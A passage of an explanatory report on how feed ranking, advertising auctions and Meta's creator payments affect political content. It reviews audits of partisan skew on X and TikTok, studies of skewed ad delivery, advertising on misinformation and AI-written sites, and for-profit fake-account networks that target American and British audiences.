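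Political content is also distinct from hostile content, although the two often occur together. Efstratiou and colleagues reanalysed Milli and colleagues' data to see which accounts reached more people in the ranked feed. Accounts that posted a lot of agitating material gained reach. Among accounts with similar levels of agitation, those that posted more about politics lost reach. The Associated Press, Reuters and the *New York Times* were among the accounts that lost the most. This suggests that Twitter's feed in early 2023 promoted quarrels more than political information. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because a language model classified which tweets were agitating, and it matched a human coder only moderately well.

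### What people say they want

A platform's defense that it gives people what they want would be weaker for political tweets than for tweets overall. When Milli and colleagues asked participants whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one, the political tweets in the engagement-based feed scored 0.18 standard deviations lower than those in the chronological feed, although the engagement-based feed scored higher overall, by only 0.06 standard deviations.

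The researchers then built a third feed from the same answers. They gave each tweet 1 point for a yes, 0 for indifference and −1 for a no, and kept the ten with the highest scores. The tweets in this feed were happier, less partisan and less hostile than those in the engagement-based one.

Most of the drop in hostility, however, came from showing people fewer tweets from their political opponents. A Democrat's new feed, for example, contained fewer tweets from Republicans and fewer attacks on Democrats, but about as many attacks on Republicans as before. The new feed also had no significantly different effect on how people felt about either party. Each participant had only about 20 tweets to choose from, and Twitter's ranking had picked around half of them, so there may have been few polite tweets from opponents to include.

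In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar gap in people's values. They recruited 715 American users of X in September and October 2024 and asked what mattered to them in life. A language model labelled the posts in their feeds for 19 values from a standard psychological scale, including tradition, caring and concern for nature. The main comparison included only posts from accounts each person followed.

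For each participant, the researchers compared two rankings of the 19 values using a correlation, which is 1 if the orders match and −1 if one reverses the other. Participants' own values matched those in posts from accounts they followed moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30, but their correlation with the values that X's algorithm amplified was −0.15. People had chosen accounts that roughly suited them, but the algorithm tended to pick the posts that suited them less.

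The ranking showed more posts about obeying rules, keeping society secure and respecting tradition, and fewer about caring for others. These labels don't measure hostility, because someone can call for public order kindly or furiously.

### Thoughtful replies and angry ones

Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are responsible. Participants mostly liked and reposted posts that matched their values, but the posts they replied to matched much less well. Among Democrats, the correlation with their values was 0.41 for reposts and −0.07 for replies. If a Democrat replies to an infuriating post, X's system may predict more such replies and show that person more infuriating posts, which would lead to more replies. The system's high weight on replies would strengthen this loop.

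This explanation is plausible, but the researchers haven't tested it causally and have little data on it. Replies made up 6.8% of reactions, so if that share applies to the 961 reactions they analysed, the data include only about 65 replies. In the audit by Morosini and colleagues, the agents could read replies but not write any, and the left-leaning ones still saw far more toxic posts in the ranked feed. The effect therefore doesn't require angry replies from the user, although X's model may have learned from the replies of similar people.

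Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, gave a similar explanation, writing that the reply predictor had been the largest cause of "ragebait", according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). Bier added that X had recently given the predictor 15 times more influence on posts from friends, and that this had reduced ragebait about tenfold. Bier gave no data for this.

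Li and Gao, by contrast, class replies as thoughtful engagement, because writing a reply takes more effort than pressing a button. They studied tweets from the 2024 American election that linked to news sites, and counted a tweet as misinformation if the site had low credibility, without checking the claim. Among tweets with the same total engagement, replies made up 33% of the reactions to tweets linking to low-credibility sites and 46% of the reactions to tweets linking to high-credibility ones.

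X adds up the predicted reactions to a post, so enough likes and reposts can make up for a lack of replies. Suppose a careful report has a 2% chance of a reply and a 1% chance of a repost, and a dubious one has a 1% chance of a reply and a 15% chance of a repost. Under the 2023 weights, and leaving likes aside, the careful report scores 0.280 and the dubious one 0.285. Lowering the reply weight to 5.0 might reduce ragebait, but it would also widen the dubious report's lead, with scores of 0.110 for the careful report and 0.200 for the dubious one.

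Li and Gao tested different scoring rules by rebuilding X's 2023 system and running it on simulated users. Changing the scoring weights did little to reduce the extra exposure given to low-credibility tweets, and sometimes increased it. Requiring a minimum level of predicted replies and quotes before boosting a post worked better in the simulation.

Both views of replies may be partly right, since someone who spends ten minutes answering an insulting post has made an effort and is still angry. Researchers could learn more by reading the replies, because counting them doesn't distinguish between corrections, questions and insults.

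### Does the ranking favour one party?

Most audits of Twitter and X have found that the ranked feed gives right-leaning material extra exposure. Morosini and colleagues found this for both left-leaning and right-leaning test accounts. *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (Duskin, Schafer and colleagues, 2025) found a smaller rightward shift during the 2022 midterm elections, using 18 automated accounts that followed people but never liked or posted anything.

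TikTok's feed also skewed towards Republicans. Accounts that had watched Republican videos received about 11.5% more material supporting their side than the Democratic accounts did, while Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more material from the opposing side. Most of that opposing material was attacks. Videos praising the other party were about equally rare for both groups, but Democratic accounts saw attacks on their own party at a rate of 14.2%, compared with 5.8% for Republican accounts.

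Ranking for engagement doesn't always help the right. *Auditing TikTok’s Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives* notes that the same team had found a left-leaning skew in YouTube's American recommendations in 2023. The values study found a difference between users rather than between parties' posts. X's ranking fitted Republicans' values better than Democrats', with correlations of −0.04 for Republicans and −0.23 for Democrats. When the researchers repeated the study, the Republican correlation was slightly positive and the Democratic one was still negative.

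The accounts a person follows explain much of their feed's political slant, and in Duskin and colleagues' audit they mattered more than the ranking did. But the ranking shifted feeds to the right whether an account's network leaned left, right or neither, so follows can't be the whole explanation. They explain even less on TikTok, where recommendations supply nearly the whole feed.

If Twitter's ranking system showed more right-leaning posts in 2020, it seems unlikely that this was simply because there were more of them. Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Retweeting patterns reveal partisan asymmetries in information sharing*, scored users by the news sources they shared during the 2020 election campaign and its aftermath. In an average month, left-of-centre users outnumbered right-of-centre users by about two to one. Those figures only cover people who shared news from rated sources, and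 the balance on X may have changed since. In the 2024 audit, right-leaning posts were more than twice as common as left-leaning ones even in the chronological feeds. However, the test agents had chosen whom to follow from X's suggestions, so the imbalance might reflect those suggestions as well as the supply of posts.

How attention is spread among authors may also matter more than the number of posts. Li and colleagues found that in 2020 Republican users focused their attention on a small group of influential accounts, while Democrats spread theirs more widely. Ibrahim and colleagues found the TikTok skew mainly among Republican channels with a large reach. A system that favours already popular posts might help the side with a few very large accounts, although neither study tested this.

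Ibrahim and colleagues tried to explain the TikTok skew with 48 models that chose videos only by public measures such as likes, comments, plays and follower numbers. Together, these measures couldn't account for the skew, which was substantially larger than the models predicted. This is evidence against simple popularity as the cause, but it doesn't rule out engagement in general, because TikTok has private data that the researchers lacked, probably including how long people watch each video. The starting videos also came from different kinds of channels. Most of the Democratic channels belonged to elected officials, while the Republican ones more often belonged to independent creators, and TikTok may have treated their audiences differently.

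Efstratiou and colleagues' reanalysis of Twitter gives more support to engagement as an explanation. Right-leaning accounts reached more people in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, but they also posted more agitating material and received more attention from Twitter's owner, Elon Musk. Once the researchers adjusted for these differences and for verification, leaning right was no longer associated with greater reach, although leaning left was still associated with reduced reach.

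Elon Musk's ownership of Twitter can't explain the skew that Huszár and colleagues reported, because he bought the company in October 2022, after they had published. By February 2023, in a politically balanced group of 376 participants, his account appeared in the chronological feeds of 94 people and the ranked feeds of 179. Other accounts gained reach if he had replied to or reposted them. He had done so with 99 right-leaning accounts, about twice as many as expected if he had been even-handed, and 28 left-leaning accounts, about half as many as expected.

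Adjusting for Musk's attention therefore doesn't rule out the owner's influence. If Musk's replies bring right-leaning accounts a larger audience, he is part of the cause, even if nobody changed the ranking to help them. The data can't show whether anyone did. Twitter's published code contained labels for Democrats, Republicans and Musk's own tweets, though Efstratiou and colleagues think they were probably there for testing and monitoring. The skew is a political side effect, like the bakery's jokes, if the ranking system drifted to the right while maximising replies, but not if its owner tilted it that way to serve a political goal.

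The available designs can separate some of these explanations but not all of them:

| Design | What it can separate | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment to a ranked or chronological feed, as in Huszár and colleagues' experiment | The feed's effect from differences between users | Why the ranked feed favours one side |
| Both feeds for the same person, as in Milli and colleagues | Ranking from the choice of whom to follow, if strangers' posts are left out | Engagement from the owner's choices |
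| Test accounts, as in Ibrahim and colleagues | The platform's response from differences in how left and right behave | Supply of content, private engagement data and internal rules |
| Rebuilt ranking code, as in Li and Gao | One scoring rule from another | Whether the real platform behaves like the simulation |

To separate supply from ranking, researchers would need to see the 1,500 candidate posts as well as the posts that X finally shows. If right-leaning posts made up 30% of both, the final ranking would have added no skew, though the earlier selection of candidates still might have. Separating the effect of engagement from that of the owner's choices would require an experiment that changes one weight at a time. X's cut in the reply weight was close to such an experiment. If a team had run the same test accounts before and after the cut, a fall in hostile posts would have pointed to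 replies as a cause, provided that X changed nothing else in those weeks.

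## How do automated advertising systems affect political content?

The auctions that fill advertising slots can also have political side effects, because they determine who sees a political or civic message and which websites earn money. In the studies below, the commercial agents are the platforms' auction and delivery systems, and the advertisers are companies, political campaigns and researchers.

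### How an auction works

When someone opens a local news site with an empty advertising slot, the site's ad server, a program that manages its advertising space, offers the slot on an ad exchange, which runs an auction while the page loads. *U.S. et al. v. Google LLC*, a guide by the law firm Jenner & Block, describes how an exchange collects bids from several buying tools and ranks them almost instantly. Each tool bids for its advertisers using the data it has about the reader, and the winner's advertisement appears on the page.

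The exchange then takes a cut and passes on the rest. Google's exchange kept 20%, according to Tech Policy Press' *Key Excerpts Judge Rules Google Monopolized Digital Advertising Tech*. At that rate, a winning bid of $5 per thousand views leaves $4 for the site, before any other intermediaries' fees.

Facebook sells its own slots and keeps the money, and the highest bid doesn't always win. Its system also predicts how each user will respond. Leaving out an adjustment for the advertisement's quality, the score is roughly

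score = bid per click × predicted chance of a click

An advertiser that bids 50p per click with a 1% chance of a click scores 0.5p, and loses to one that bids 30p with a 2% chance and scores 0.6p. Many advertisers just set a budget and a goal, such as clicks, and Facebook bids for them.

### When shops outbid everyone else

A shop's bid for advertising space can affect who sees an unrelated advertisement. *Algorithmic Bias?* (Lambrecht and Tucker, 2019) reports on a Facebook advertisement for careers in science and technology, which a small website ran in 191 countries. The website asked Facebook to show the advertisement to both men and women, but men saw it about 2.5 million times and women about 2.0 million times. The gap was largest among people aged 35 to 44, where men saw it 45% more often than women.

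Women's behaviour on Facebook and their status in each country don't explain why the advertisement reached fewer women than men. Women who saw it were more likely to click on it (0.167% of views, against 0.131% for men), so a system built to get clicks would be expected to favour women. Women also used Facebook more than men did. The ratio of women to men reached wasn't related to World Bank measures of women's education, work and equality in each country.

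The remaining explanation is price. Facebook recommended bidding about 5 cents more per click to reach women, when the average recommended bid was 45 cents. At a separate online retailer, women who clicked on advertisements were more likely than men to put something in their shopping basket, which suggests that shops could afford to pay more for women's attention. A system designed to minimise the cost of views would therefore show the careers advertisement to men.

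This is the clearest case of an unintended advertising effect, since nobody involved wanted to keep women away from science. Lambrecht and Tucker measured the gap, but their explanation is partly an inference because they couldn't see the rival bids, and they call their evidence on this point "suggestive rather than conclusive". They found similar gaps on Google's display network, Instagram and Twitter, although on Instagram women were also less likely to click. They then tried to fix the problem by running a separate campaign for each sex, but Facebook rejected it because job advertisements may not exclude men or women.

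Tucker argues in Scientific American's *Science Career Ads Are Disproportionately Seen by Men* that the same imbalance would occur in ads for any product or service, including housing and health care. It could presumably affect civic messages too. Suppose a charity bids 50p per click for an ad reminding people to register to vote. The charity competes with shops for 1,000 views by men and 1,000 by women. The best rival score varies evenly across the ranges in the table, and the winner pays the best rival's score. All the numbers are invented.

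| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted chance of a click on the reminder | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Charity's score per view | 1.0p | 1.2p |
| Best rival score | 0.5p to 1.5p | 0.8p to 2.0p |
| Views the charity wins | 500 | 333 |
| Average price per click | 38p | 42p |

Women get only 40% of the reminders, although they are more interested in them than men are. If shops valued women's attention no more than men's, the charity would win 700 of the women's views instead of 333. The charity would have to raise its bid for women to about 58p to win half of their views against the shops.

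The charity may not notice this, because it pays nothing for the auctions it loses and the prices of the clicks it buys look similar. Lambrecht and Tucker found that the average click cost about 12 cents for both sexes. They didn't test a political or civic advertisement, so the size of this effect in politics is unknown.

### Cheap supporters and expensive opponents

Predicted responses can also skew which group sees an advertisement, even when other advertisers value both groups equally. To test this, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) spent about $13,700 on political advertisements on Facebook for *Ad Delivery Algorithms*. Most copied real ones from the campaigns of Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders, and a neutral one encouraged people to vote.

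Facebook tells advertisers where its users are, but not which party they support. The researchers therefore uploaded a list of registered Democrats from one part of North Carolina and registered Republicans from another, then swapped the regions in other lists. The location of each view showed the viewer's party.

Democrats made up about 69% of the people shown the Sanders advertisement, 39% of those shown the Trump one and 47% of those shown the neutral one. All three had the same target audience, budget and timing, so the differences must have come from their content.

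Another test used advertisements that looked identical to users and sent everyone who clicked to the same voter information. Facebook's software, however, received a different page for each link, either the Trump campaign's site, the Sanders campaign's site or a neutral one. Reaching the same number of conservatives cost up to 1.5 times as much with the Sanders site as with the Trump site. Users were all reacting to the same thing, so Facebook's system must have delivered the advertisements partly based on the page its software received.

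In a longer test, the researchers tried to reach nearly everyone in a target group over seven days. The Trump advertisement reached 21,792 people in a conservative audience, while the Sanders one reached 17,964. Among liberals, the Sanders advertisement cost $21 per thousand people reached and the Trump one more than $40. The neutral advertisement reached about equal numbers of liberals and conservatives, and on the first day it cost about the same to show to either group. This suggests that shops weren't bidding much more for one group than the other, and that the price gap came mainly from Facebook's predictions.

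Ali and colleagues found no significant skew when they targeted campaign donors, perhaps because Facebook had too little information about them, and the skew tended to be smaller in larger audiences. They could study only their own advertisements, which had small budgets. Most political advertisements also have small budgets, and research they cite found that 82% of those on Facebook cost less than $100.

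These prices give a campaign a reason to write for its supporters, who are cheaper to reach. Ali and colleagues didn't study whether campaigns do this. It also isn't obvious that showing people more messages from the other side would help. Ali and colleagues mention research by Bail and colleagues in which such messages seemed to make people more partisan.

### Do the older findings still hold?

More recent evidence suggests that political advertisements still reach uneven audiences. *Gender-based discrepancies in the algorithmic delivery of political ads on social media* (Bär, Corso and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 110,000 advertisements that parties and candidates ran on Facebook and Instagram before the 2024 European Parliament elections. It included only advertisements that didn't target either sex, and subtracted women's share of viewers from men's.

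This gap was 6.2 percentage points more in men's favour for populist parties than for others, after adjustments for content, age targeting, country and several other factors. If a mainstream party's advertisement had an evenly split audience, a comparable populist party's advertisement would have an audience of about 53% men and 47% women. Compared with centrist parties, the gap was 7.0 points more in men's favour for far-right parties and 7.4 points more in women's favour for far-left ones.

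Shops that bid heavily to reach women would make women more expensive to reach for every party, so this bidding can't easily explain a difference between parties. It might help explain why men accounted for 54.1% of all views in the study. Bär and colleagues suspect that the parties differ because Meta's system learned from past engagement which users respond to which parties. That would fit Ali and colleagues' experiments, but Bär and colleagues' data are observational and can't show the cause.

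The finding about careers may be more out of date than the political ones. In a 2022 settlement with the American government, Meta agreed to change its advertising technology. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) audits the resulting system, which is meant to even out the delivery of ads for opportunities such as jobs and housing but doesn't cover political ads. Researchers are still looking for ways to reduce skew when a platform lacks data on its users' sex or race, as in *Into the Unknown* (2026).

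Platforms have also taken over more of the advertiser's work since 2019. With Meta's Advantage+ tools, an advertiser provides a goal, a budget, a country and material such as pictures, and the system decides who sees which version, where and at what price (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Advantage+*). Meta announced an "end-to-end" set of AI tools in June 2026 (Hale, 2026, *Meta announces 'end-to-end' suite of AI advertising and marketing tools*) and in October added AI agents that create and adjust campaigns (Engage, 2026, *Meta porta gli agenti AI in Ads Manager*). Its terms from 30 October make advertisers solely responsible for the changes its AI makes to their advertisements (Rijo, 2026, *Meta's AI rewrites the ads. From October 30, advertisers carry the risk*).

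Automated advertising tools probably make the platform's predictions more important. Ali and colleagues warned that advertisers who choose a broad audience leave more of the decision about who sees the advertisement to the platform, and an advertiser who names only a country leaves nearly all of it. The tools might also change what advertisements say. If a system tries ten versions of a bakery's advertisement and spends the budget on the most popular one, it could choose a version with a joke about parking. But the reports on these tools cover products and contract terms, and don't measure either effect.

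### Who pays for misinformation sites?

Advertising auctions also fund websites whose content the advertisers might dislike. Stanford HAI's *Digital Advertisers Often Fund Misinformation Unwittingly* describes a 2024 study of this problem by a team that included the economist Erik Brynjolfsson. Companies that use automated systems to buy ads learn a lot about the people who see the ads, but little about the websites where the ads appear.

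One study combined ratings of 5,485 websites with records of who advertised on them from 2019 to 2021. Rating organisations or earlier researchers had classed 1,276 of the sites as publishers of misinformation, and about three-quarters of those carried advertising. Among the 100 most active advertisers in each year, about 80% of those using automated advertising platforms in a given week had ads on at least one misinformation site that week, compared with about 8% of those not using such platforms.

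The researchers didn't assign companies to use these platforms at random, so companies that use them may differ from the others in other relevant ways, such as how widely they advertise. The measured difference between the two groups remained substantial after the researchers adjusted for industry and changes over time. The data count appearances, not money.

In a survey of executives and managers, only 20% believed that their company's advertisements had recently appeared on misinformation sites. Many asked the researchers to check, and about 81% of the companies that the researchers could find in their data had advertised on such sites. The managers who asked may not be typical, but the gap is large enough to suggest that much of the advertising funding for these sites is accidental.

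Customers cared more than many managers expected about companies advertising on misinformation sites. The researchers asked 4,039 Americans to choose a $25 gift card, then told some of them that the company they had picked had recently advertised on such sites. These people were 13 percentage points more likely than a control group to switch to another company's card. The effect was still 10 points when the researchers also explained that advertising platforms play a large part in placing the advertisements. People who switched gave up, on average, about $9.85 of the card's value to them.

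Telling managers about the platforms' role had less effect and didn't increase overall demand for information about which platforms place the fewest advertisements on misinformation sites. Demand rose by 36 points among managers who were unsure about their own company's advertising and hadn't realised that it appeared on such sites, but this group had only 68 people and the researchers hadn't planned the comparison.

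The study therefore measures where advertisements appeared and how people reacted when they found out, but not how much political misinformation the money produced. The ratings apply to whole websites, which may publish false stories about health as well as politics, and some owners would keep publishing for ideological reasons if the advertising stopped.

### Advertising on AI-written sites

Language models have made it much cheaper to fill a website with articles. *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* (Jordaan, 2026) reports that more than 15,000 AI-generated news sites had been identified in French alone by July 2026. These sites are content farms if their owners only want advertising money, but others that look similar have political backers. *Explaining pink slime* (Rijo, 2026) describes automated or partisan sites that pose as local newspapers and steadily publish articles about school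 boards and county budgets. Money from automated advertising also reaches these sites.

Monthly advertising requests from low-quality AI-written pages rose from 184 million in January 2026 to 834 million in September, according to DoubleVerify, a company that measures online advertising (Flynn and Fischer (2026), in *AI slop websites rise fivefold with GEO optimization*). A request only means that a page offered an ad slot for sale. If advertisers had filled every slot in September at a hypothetical price of $1 per thousand views, they would have paid $834,000, of which the sites would have kept about $667,000 after a 20% fee. That would support many cheap websites, but it is tiny compared with Meta's revenue. The real figure could be much higher or lower, depending on prices, how many slots remained empty and how much of the market DoubleVerify can see.

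The owners of one such business, Brown Brothers Media, say their sites get 50 million page views a month. Harrison Dupré and Christian found in *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire* (2026) that the company bought real news sites and filled them with AI-generated material under the names of fake writers. Two weeks later, they reported in *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* (2026) that the company had stopped publishing, at least temporarily, after their investigation.

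A town that loses its newspaper in this way could also lose coverage of its council, even if the new owners publish nothing about politics. To measure that effect, researchers would have to compare how political reporting changed on sites that were sold with how it changed on similar sites that kept their owners. They would also need to account for the possibility that a struggling newspaper would have closed anyway.

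## How much political content comes from accounts run for profit?

Nobody has measured what share of all political posts comes from accounts run for profit. Platforms often don't know why someone is posting, and they publish little of what they do know. The best data cover a narrower group, the networks of fake accounts that Meta caught around the 2020 American election. More recent investigations have found people using AI tools to post about countries whose politics they barely follow, but these individual cases may not be typical. People run most of the accounts in this evidence, with varying amounts of help from software.

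### The networks that Meta removed

Appel and colleagues studied 49 networks that hid who was behind them and targeted American users between June 2020 and February 2021. Meta had classed 13 of them as CIB, including Rally Forge's, and 36 as FMOs. Sixteen of the FMOs came from the Balkans and 11 from South Asia.

As part of a larger project on the election, Meta gave the researchers data on how many users had seen the networks' posts. Most earlier studies had to estimate this from who followed or mentioned an account. Meta also paid for the research and employs some of the authors, although three academics had the final say over the text.

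Together the 49 networks had 4,101 Facebook accounts and made 81,729 posts in almost eight months, which isn't many on a platform with about 250 million adult users in the United States. They paid to promote only 0.6% of their posts. The study doesn't measure how much of this activity was automated.

Meta's software classified 32% of the FMOs' Facebook posts as being about politics or social issues, compared with 65% of the CIB networks' posts. On Instagram, the shares were 24% for the FMOs and 18% for the CIB networks.

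The 32% describes 36 networks that an informal team at Meta selected because they had posted something about American politics, not for-profit accounts in general. Networks that posted only about celebrities or diets, for example, were excluded. If Meta had removed 1,000 for-profit networks of equal size and only these 36 had touched on politics, the political share across all 1,000 would have been about 1%. But a network needed only a little political content to be selected, so the selection doesn't explain why politics and social issues were the FMOs' most frequent topics.

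### How ordinary users spread the posts

On Facebook, the FMOs reached 27.7 million American adults, or 11% of active users, and the CIB networks reached 15.3 million, or 6%. The FMOs' content also got about twice as many views, 119 million against 56 million. On Instagram, the CIB networks reached far more people, 2.9 million against 34,570 for the FMOs. One possible reason is that FMOs usually wanted readers to click through to a website, and ordinary Instagram posts don't carry clickable links.

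Most people who saw this material on Facebook saw it because someone outside the network that posted it had reshared it.

| Network | Saw it from the network's accounts | Saw it through an outsider's reshare | Total viewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rally Forge (CIB) | 1.3 million | 13.0 million | 13.4 million |
| Kosovo group (FMO) | 3.6 million | 7.7 million | 10.5 million |
| FMO34 | 0.5 million | 9.4 million | 9.7 million |
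| North Macedonian group (FMO) | 0.4 million | 4.7 million | 5.0 million |
| FMO29 | 2.3 million | 0.2 million | 2.4 million |

The first two columns add up to more than the total because some people saw posts both ways. The FMOs' accounts directly reached fewer than 9.2 million people, since that figure counts people once for each FMO they followed. At least two-thirds of the 27.7 million therefore saw FMO content only through reshares.

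A small number of people did the sharing. Only 5.67% of those who saw a network's content on Facebook reshared any of it, but that can be enough. Suppose that N people see a post directly, a fraction r of viewers reshare it and each reshare reaches k new people. Every viewer then brings in m = rk more on average, and as long as m is below 1 the total audience is

N(1 + m + m² + …) = N / (1 − m)

If 5.67% of viewers reshare a post and each reshare reaches 8 new people, each viewer brings in an average of 0.45 new viewers, and 1,000 direct viewers become about 1,800. If each reshare reaches 16 new people, the average is 0.91 and the total is about 10,800, or about six times as large.

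This may help explain why so few networks did well. Rally Forge, the Kosovo group and FMO34 reached nearly 80% of the Facebook users who saw any of the 49 networks' posts, while eight networks reached fewer than 1,000 people each. Posts that were slightly more shareable, or were shared by people with slightly more friends, could have spread much further. Appel and colleagues couldn't test this because they don't know whether the successful networks deliberately sought out well-connected accounts.

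The Kosovo group reached 10.5 million people with just a comedy page it had taken over and six fake accounts. It posted memes and links to websites that copied material from Fox News. Rally Forge, by contrast, spent about $1.15 million on Facebook advertisements.

In 2020 a few networks produced most of the reach, unlike the 10,000 bakeries, each of which adds a negligible share. Real users with their own political opinions did most of the distribution. Jennifer Pan, who co-wrote the study, suggests in Stanford University's *Research reveals financial motives behind deceptive political posts* that people may reshare such posts because they take them for sincere views that match their own. She wonders whether they would behave differently if they knew the motive was commercial, but the study didn't test this.

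Facebook's ranking may also have increased how much people saw from the networks. In experiments from the same project, participants with a chronological feed or a feed without reshares saw less from the networks, but they also used Facebook less. Too few participants had seen any network content for the researchers to tell whether the feed changes or the reduced use explained the difference.

### Why the share of political views was so small

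The reach of 27.7 million people includes anyone who had even one post on their screen for more than a quarter of a second. The people the 49 networks reached on Facebook saw an average of 4.76 pieces of their content in almost eight months, or about one every seven weeks. Most saw fewer, because 1% of Facebook's active users accounted for 55% of the views.

Among survey participants who had come across any of the networks in the 41 days before the election, network content made up an average of 0.3% of the political content they viewed on Facebook. That figure includes the CIB networks as well as the FMOs. Even at the 99th percentile, the share was 3%.

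The true share was probably somewhat higher. Meta may have missed some networks, it hadn't kept all the data on the ones it found, and the study leaves out comments, which Rally Forge used a lot. The survey participants were also younger and more Democratic than the networks' typical viewers, who tended to be conservative and to spend more time on Facebook. But even if Meta had caught only a tenth of what these participants saw, the share would have been about 3%.

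The study also leaves out accounts that make money from politics without hiding who runs them. Someone who posts angry videos under their own name for the advertising money isn't part of a deceptive network, so the 0.3% doesn't cover all political content posted for profit.

### What people who saw the posts knew and believed

Exposure might still matter for the few people who saw a lot. Appel and colleagues checked this with data from 72,962 Facebook and Instagram users who had agreed to take part in surveys. Only two networks, the Kosovo group and the North Macedonian one, had reached at least 500 participants in the relevant weeks, and both were FMOs.

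The researchers compared people who had seen or engaged with each network's posts with people who hadn't. They measured how well participants told true information from false, whether they considered the 2020 election legitimate, and how often they clicked on partisan news. Before any adjustment, people who had seen or engaged with the posts tended to be worse at telling true information from false and to click on more partisan news.

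To account for differences that existed before exposure, the researchers weighted the unexposed participants so that the two groups matched on average in characteristics such as age, ideology, trust in the media and earlier news clicks. For example, if 60% of the exposed group but only 40% of the unexposed group were over 45, each unexposed person over 45 would count as 1.5 people and each younger one as two-thirds of a person.

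After this adjustment, 10 of the 12 comparisons (two networks, three outcomes, and separate tests for seeing and engaging with posts) showed no statistically significant difference. People who had engaged with the Kosovo group's posts still clicked on slightly more partisan news. People who had engaged with the North Macedonian group's posts had slightly more faith in the election, the opposite of what most critics of such networks would expect. These two results may mean little, because chance alone produces a false positive in about one of every 20 tests.

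The researchers do not interpret the results as causal because the weights can correct only for measured characteristics. A person whose relatives constantly pass on political rumours might be more likely both to see a network's posts and to believe false claims, and the survey would not necessarily capture that. Their checks showed that even modest unmeasured differences of this kind could change the estimates. The groups were also small, with only about 200 people who had engaged with the North Macedonian network.

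Hidden differences can mask a real effect as easily as create a false one. Even after the adjustment, people who had only seen the networks' posts were slightly worse at spotting false information, though the results narrowly missed statistical significance.

### From clicks on a website to payment by the platform

In 2016, groups in North Macedonia became well known for running websites about the American election. They chose the topic because it attracted clicks they could turn into money, and most of the FMOs in 2020 still worked this way. Most of what researchers know about the 2016 groups comes from journalists and a single qualitative study, so there is no measure of their reach to compare with the later figures.

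Operators no longer need a website to make money, because the major platforms now pay people directly for posts that attract an audience. Tech Policy Press' *Beyond Content* calls this revenue redistribution. Facebook had previously shared advertising revenue with publishers through Instant Articles, which opened to publishers in the Global South in 2016. Facebook could insert advertisements into their articles and take 30% of the revenue. That programme required articles, but Facebook now also pays for a single picture with a caption.

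Facebook Content Monetization, which Meta launched in 2024, covers public videos, Stories, photos and text posts. Pay depends on watch time, engagement and "qualified views", meaning views that Meta accepts as eligible, according to Meta's *New tips to help you earn on Facebook Content Monetization* (2026). Meta doesn't disclose how it weights these signals, but Cinque notes that creators can see roughly what they earn per 1,000 qualified views. In simplified form,

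payment = (qualified views ÷ 1,000) × rate

At a hypothetical rate of 50 cents per thousand qualified views, a page with three million such views a month would earn $1,500. An operator can earn more by finding a subject that gets more views per post or by publishing more posts, and AI tools make extra posts very cheap to produce.

The programme grew from about 2.7 million participants to 12 million in just over a year, according to an analysis by the news site Rest of World cited in The Next Web's *Facebook will pay TikTok and YouTube creators up to $3,000 a month*. Meta's *Creator Fast Track* (2026) reports that Facebook's total payments to creators rose by only 35% in 2025. The two figures cover slightly different periods, but the average payment per account has probably fallen, which would give each operator more reason to seek whatever gets the most views.

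*Meta Caught Paying Nazis to Post on Facebook* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the nearly $3 billion went to 16 million accounts in 2025. That averages about $190 per account, though a few large accounts may well have received most of the money.

Landymore reports that an investigation by Australia's ABC News found some of the money had gone to a white nationalist and to a white supremacist news site. Recipients like these would presumably post about politics without being paid, so a count of paid political accounts would overstate the number that post only for money.

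Meta has rules against paying for some content, including false claims. The Social Science Research Council's *(De)monetizing Repeat Disinformers*, a study of 290 Facebook pages that fact-checkers had each flagged at least ten times, suggests that these rules often fail. It reports that Meta had invited accounts with as many as 464 fact-checks against them to join the programme. Some accounts received up to 30 "false" ratings before Meta paused their payments.

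Outsiders often can't tell whether a page is being paid. Nieman Lab describes a ProPublica investigation of 95 Facebook pages that regularly posted invented headlines, often about politics, and had 7.7 million followers between them. People outside the United States ran most of the pages. Meta removed 81 of them but wouldn't say whether any had been eligible for payments.

### British politics from Sri Lanka and Pakistan

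The Sri Lankan network that ISD traced in November 2025 consisted of 89 Facebook pages and 39 groups, with a combined 1.6 million followers and members. More than 90% of the pages and groups carried material about migration to the United Kingdom, nearly all of it hostile. This figure partly reflects ISD's search method, which started from hate speech against migrants and followed links to other pages. The search may have missed pages about football or pets run by the same people.

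The network's ten most popular posts had 45 million views, more than a third of the total for all 36 FMOs on Facebook over eight months of 2020. The comparison is rough because the FMO figure covers only American adults and a view may not mean the same thing in both totals. The most popular post, about a rally organised by the far-right activist Tommy Robinson, had 8.3 million views. Two Reform UK politicians shared some of the network's content.

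ISD had several reasons to think the operators were after money. Some of the pages occasionally posted in favour of immigration, and one had represented a Mexican church before it switched to AI-generated posts against migrants. The man who appeared to lead the network sold online courses in making money from Facebook. He taught students that political subjects go viral fastest and showed them how to find trending news with ChatGPT and turn it into posts.

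A Sri Lankan influencer claims to have earned $300,000 from his pages, according to Tamil Guardian's *Sri Lankan influencer cashes in on UK anti-migrant disinformation*. He also sells courses in getting rich, which gives him a reason to exaggerate, so his claim is weak evidence of how much such pages earn.

He deliberately used political content to attract an audience. DeSmog's *Sri Lankan ‘Grifters’ Pumping Out AI ‘Energy Policy Rage Bait’* (2026) quotes him as saying that he targets old people because they are the ones who dislike immigrants. DeSmog also found similar pages about British energy policy. One of them had appeared on screen in his tutorials, although it is unclear whether he ran it.

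The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *The devout Muslim making a living from Islamophobic AI slop* (2026) describes a man in Pakistan who came closer to producing political content without intending to. His Facebook page, Britain Today, had 192,000 followers and posted videos and memes attacking British Muslims. He earned about $1,500 a month from it through Meta's programme. He is a devout Muslim and has other accounts that share verses from the Quran.

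AI tools made all the page's content and even its name, he told reporters, though he also copied some videos from other platforms. A tutorial that he recommended shows how little the person needs to do:

1. Ask Google's chatbot Gemini for trending news and copy its summary.
2. Paste the summary into CapCut, a video editor, which generates a video from the text.
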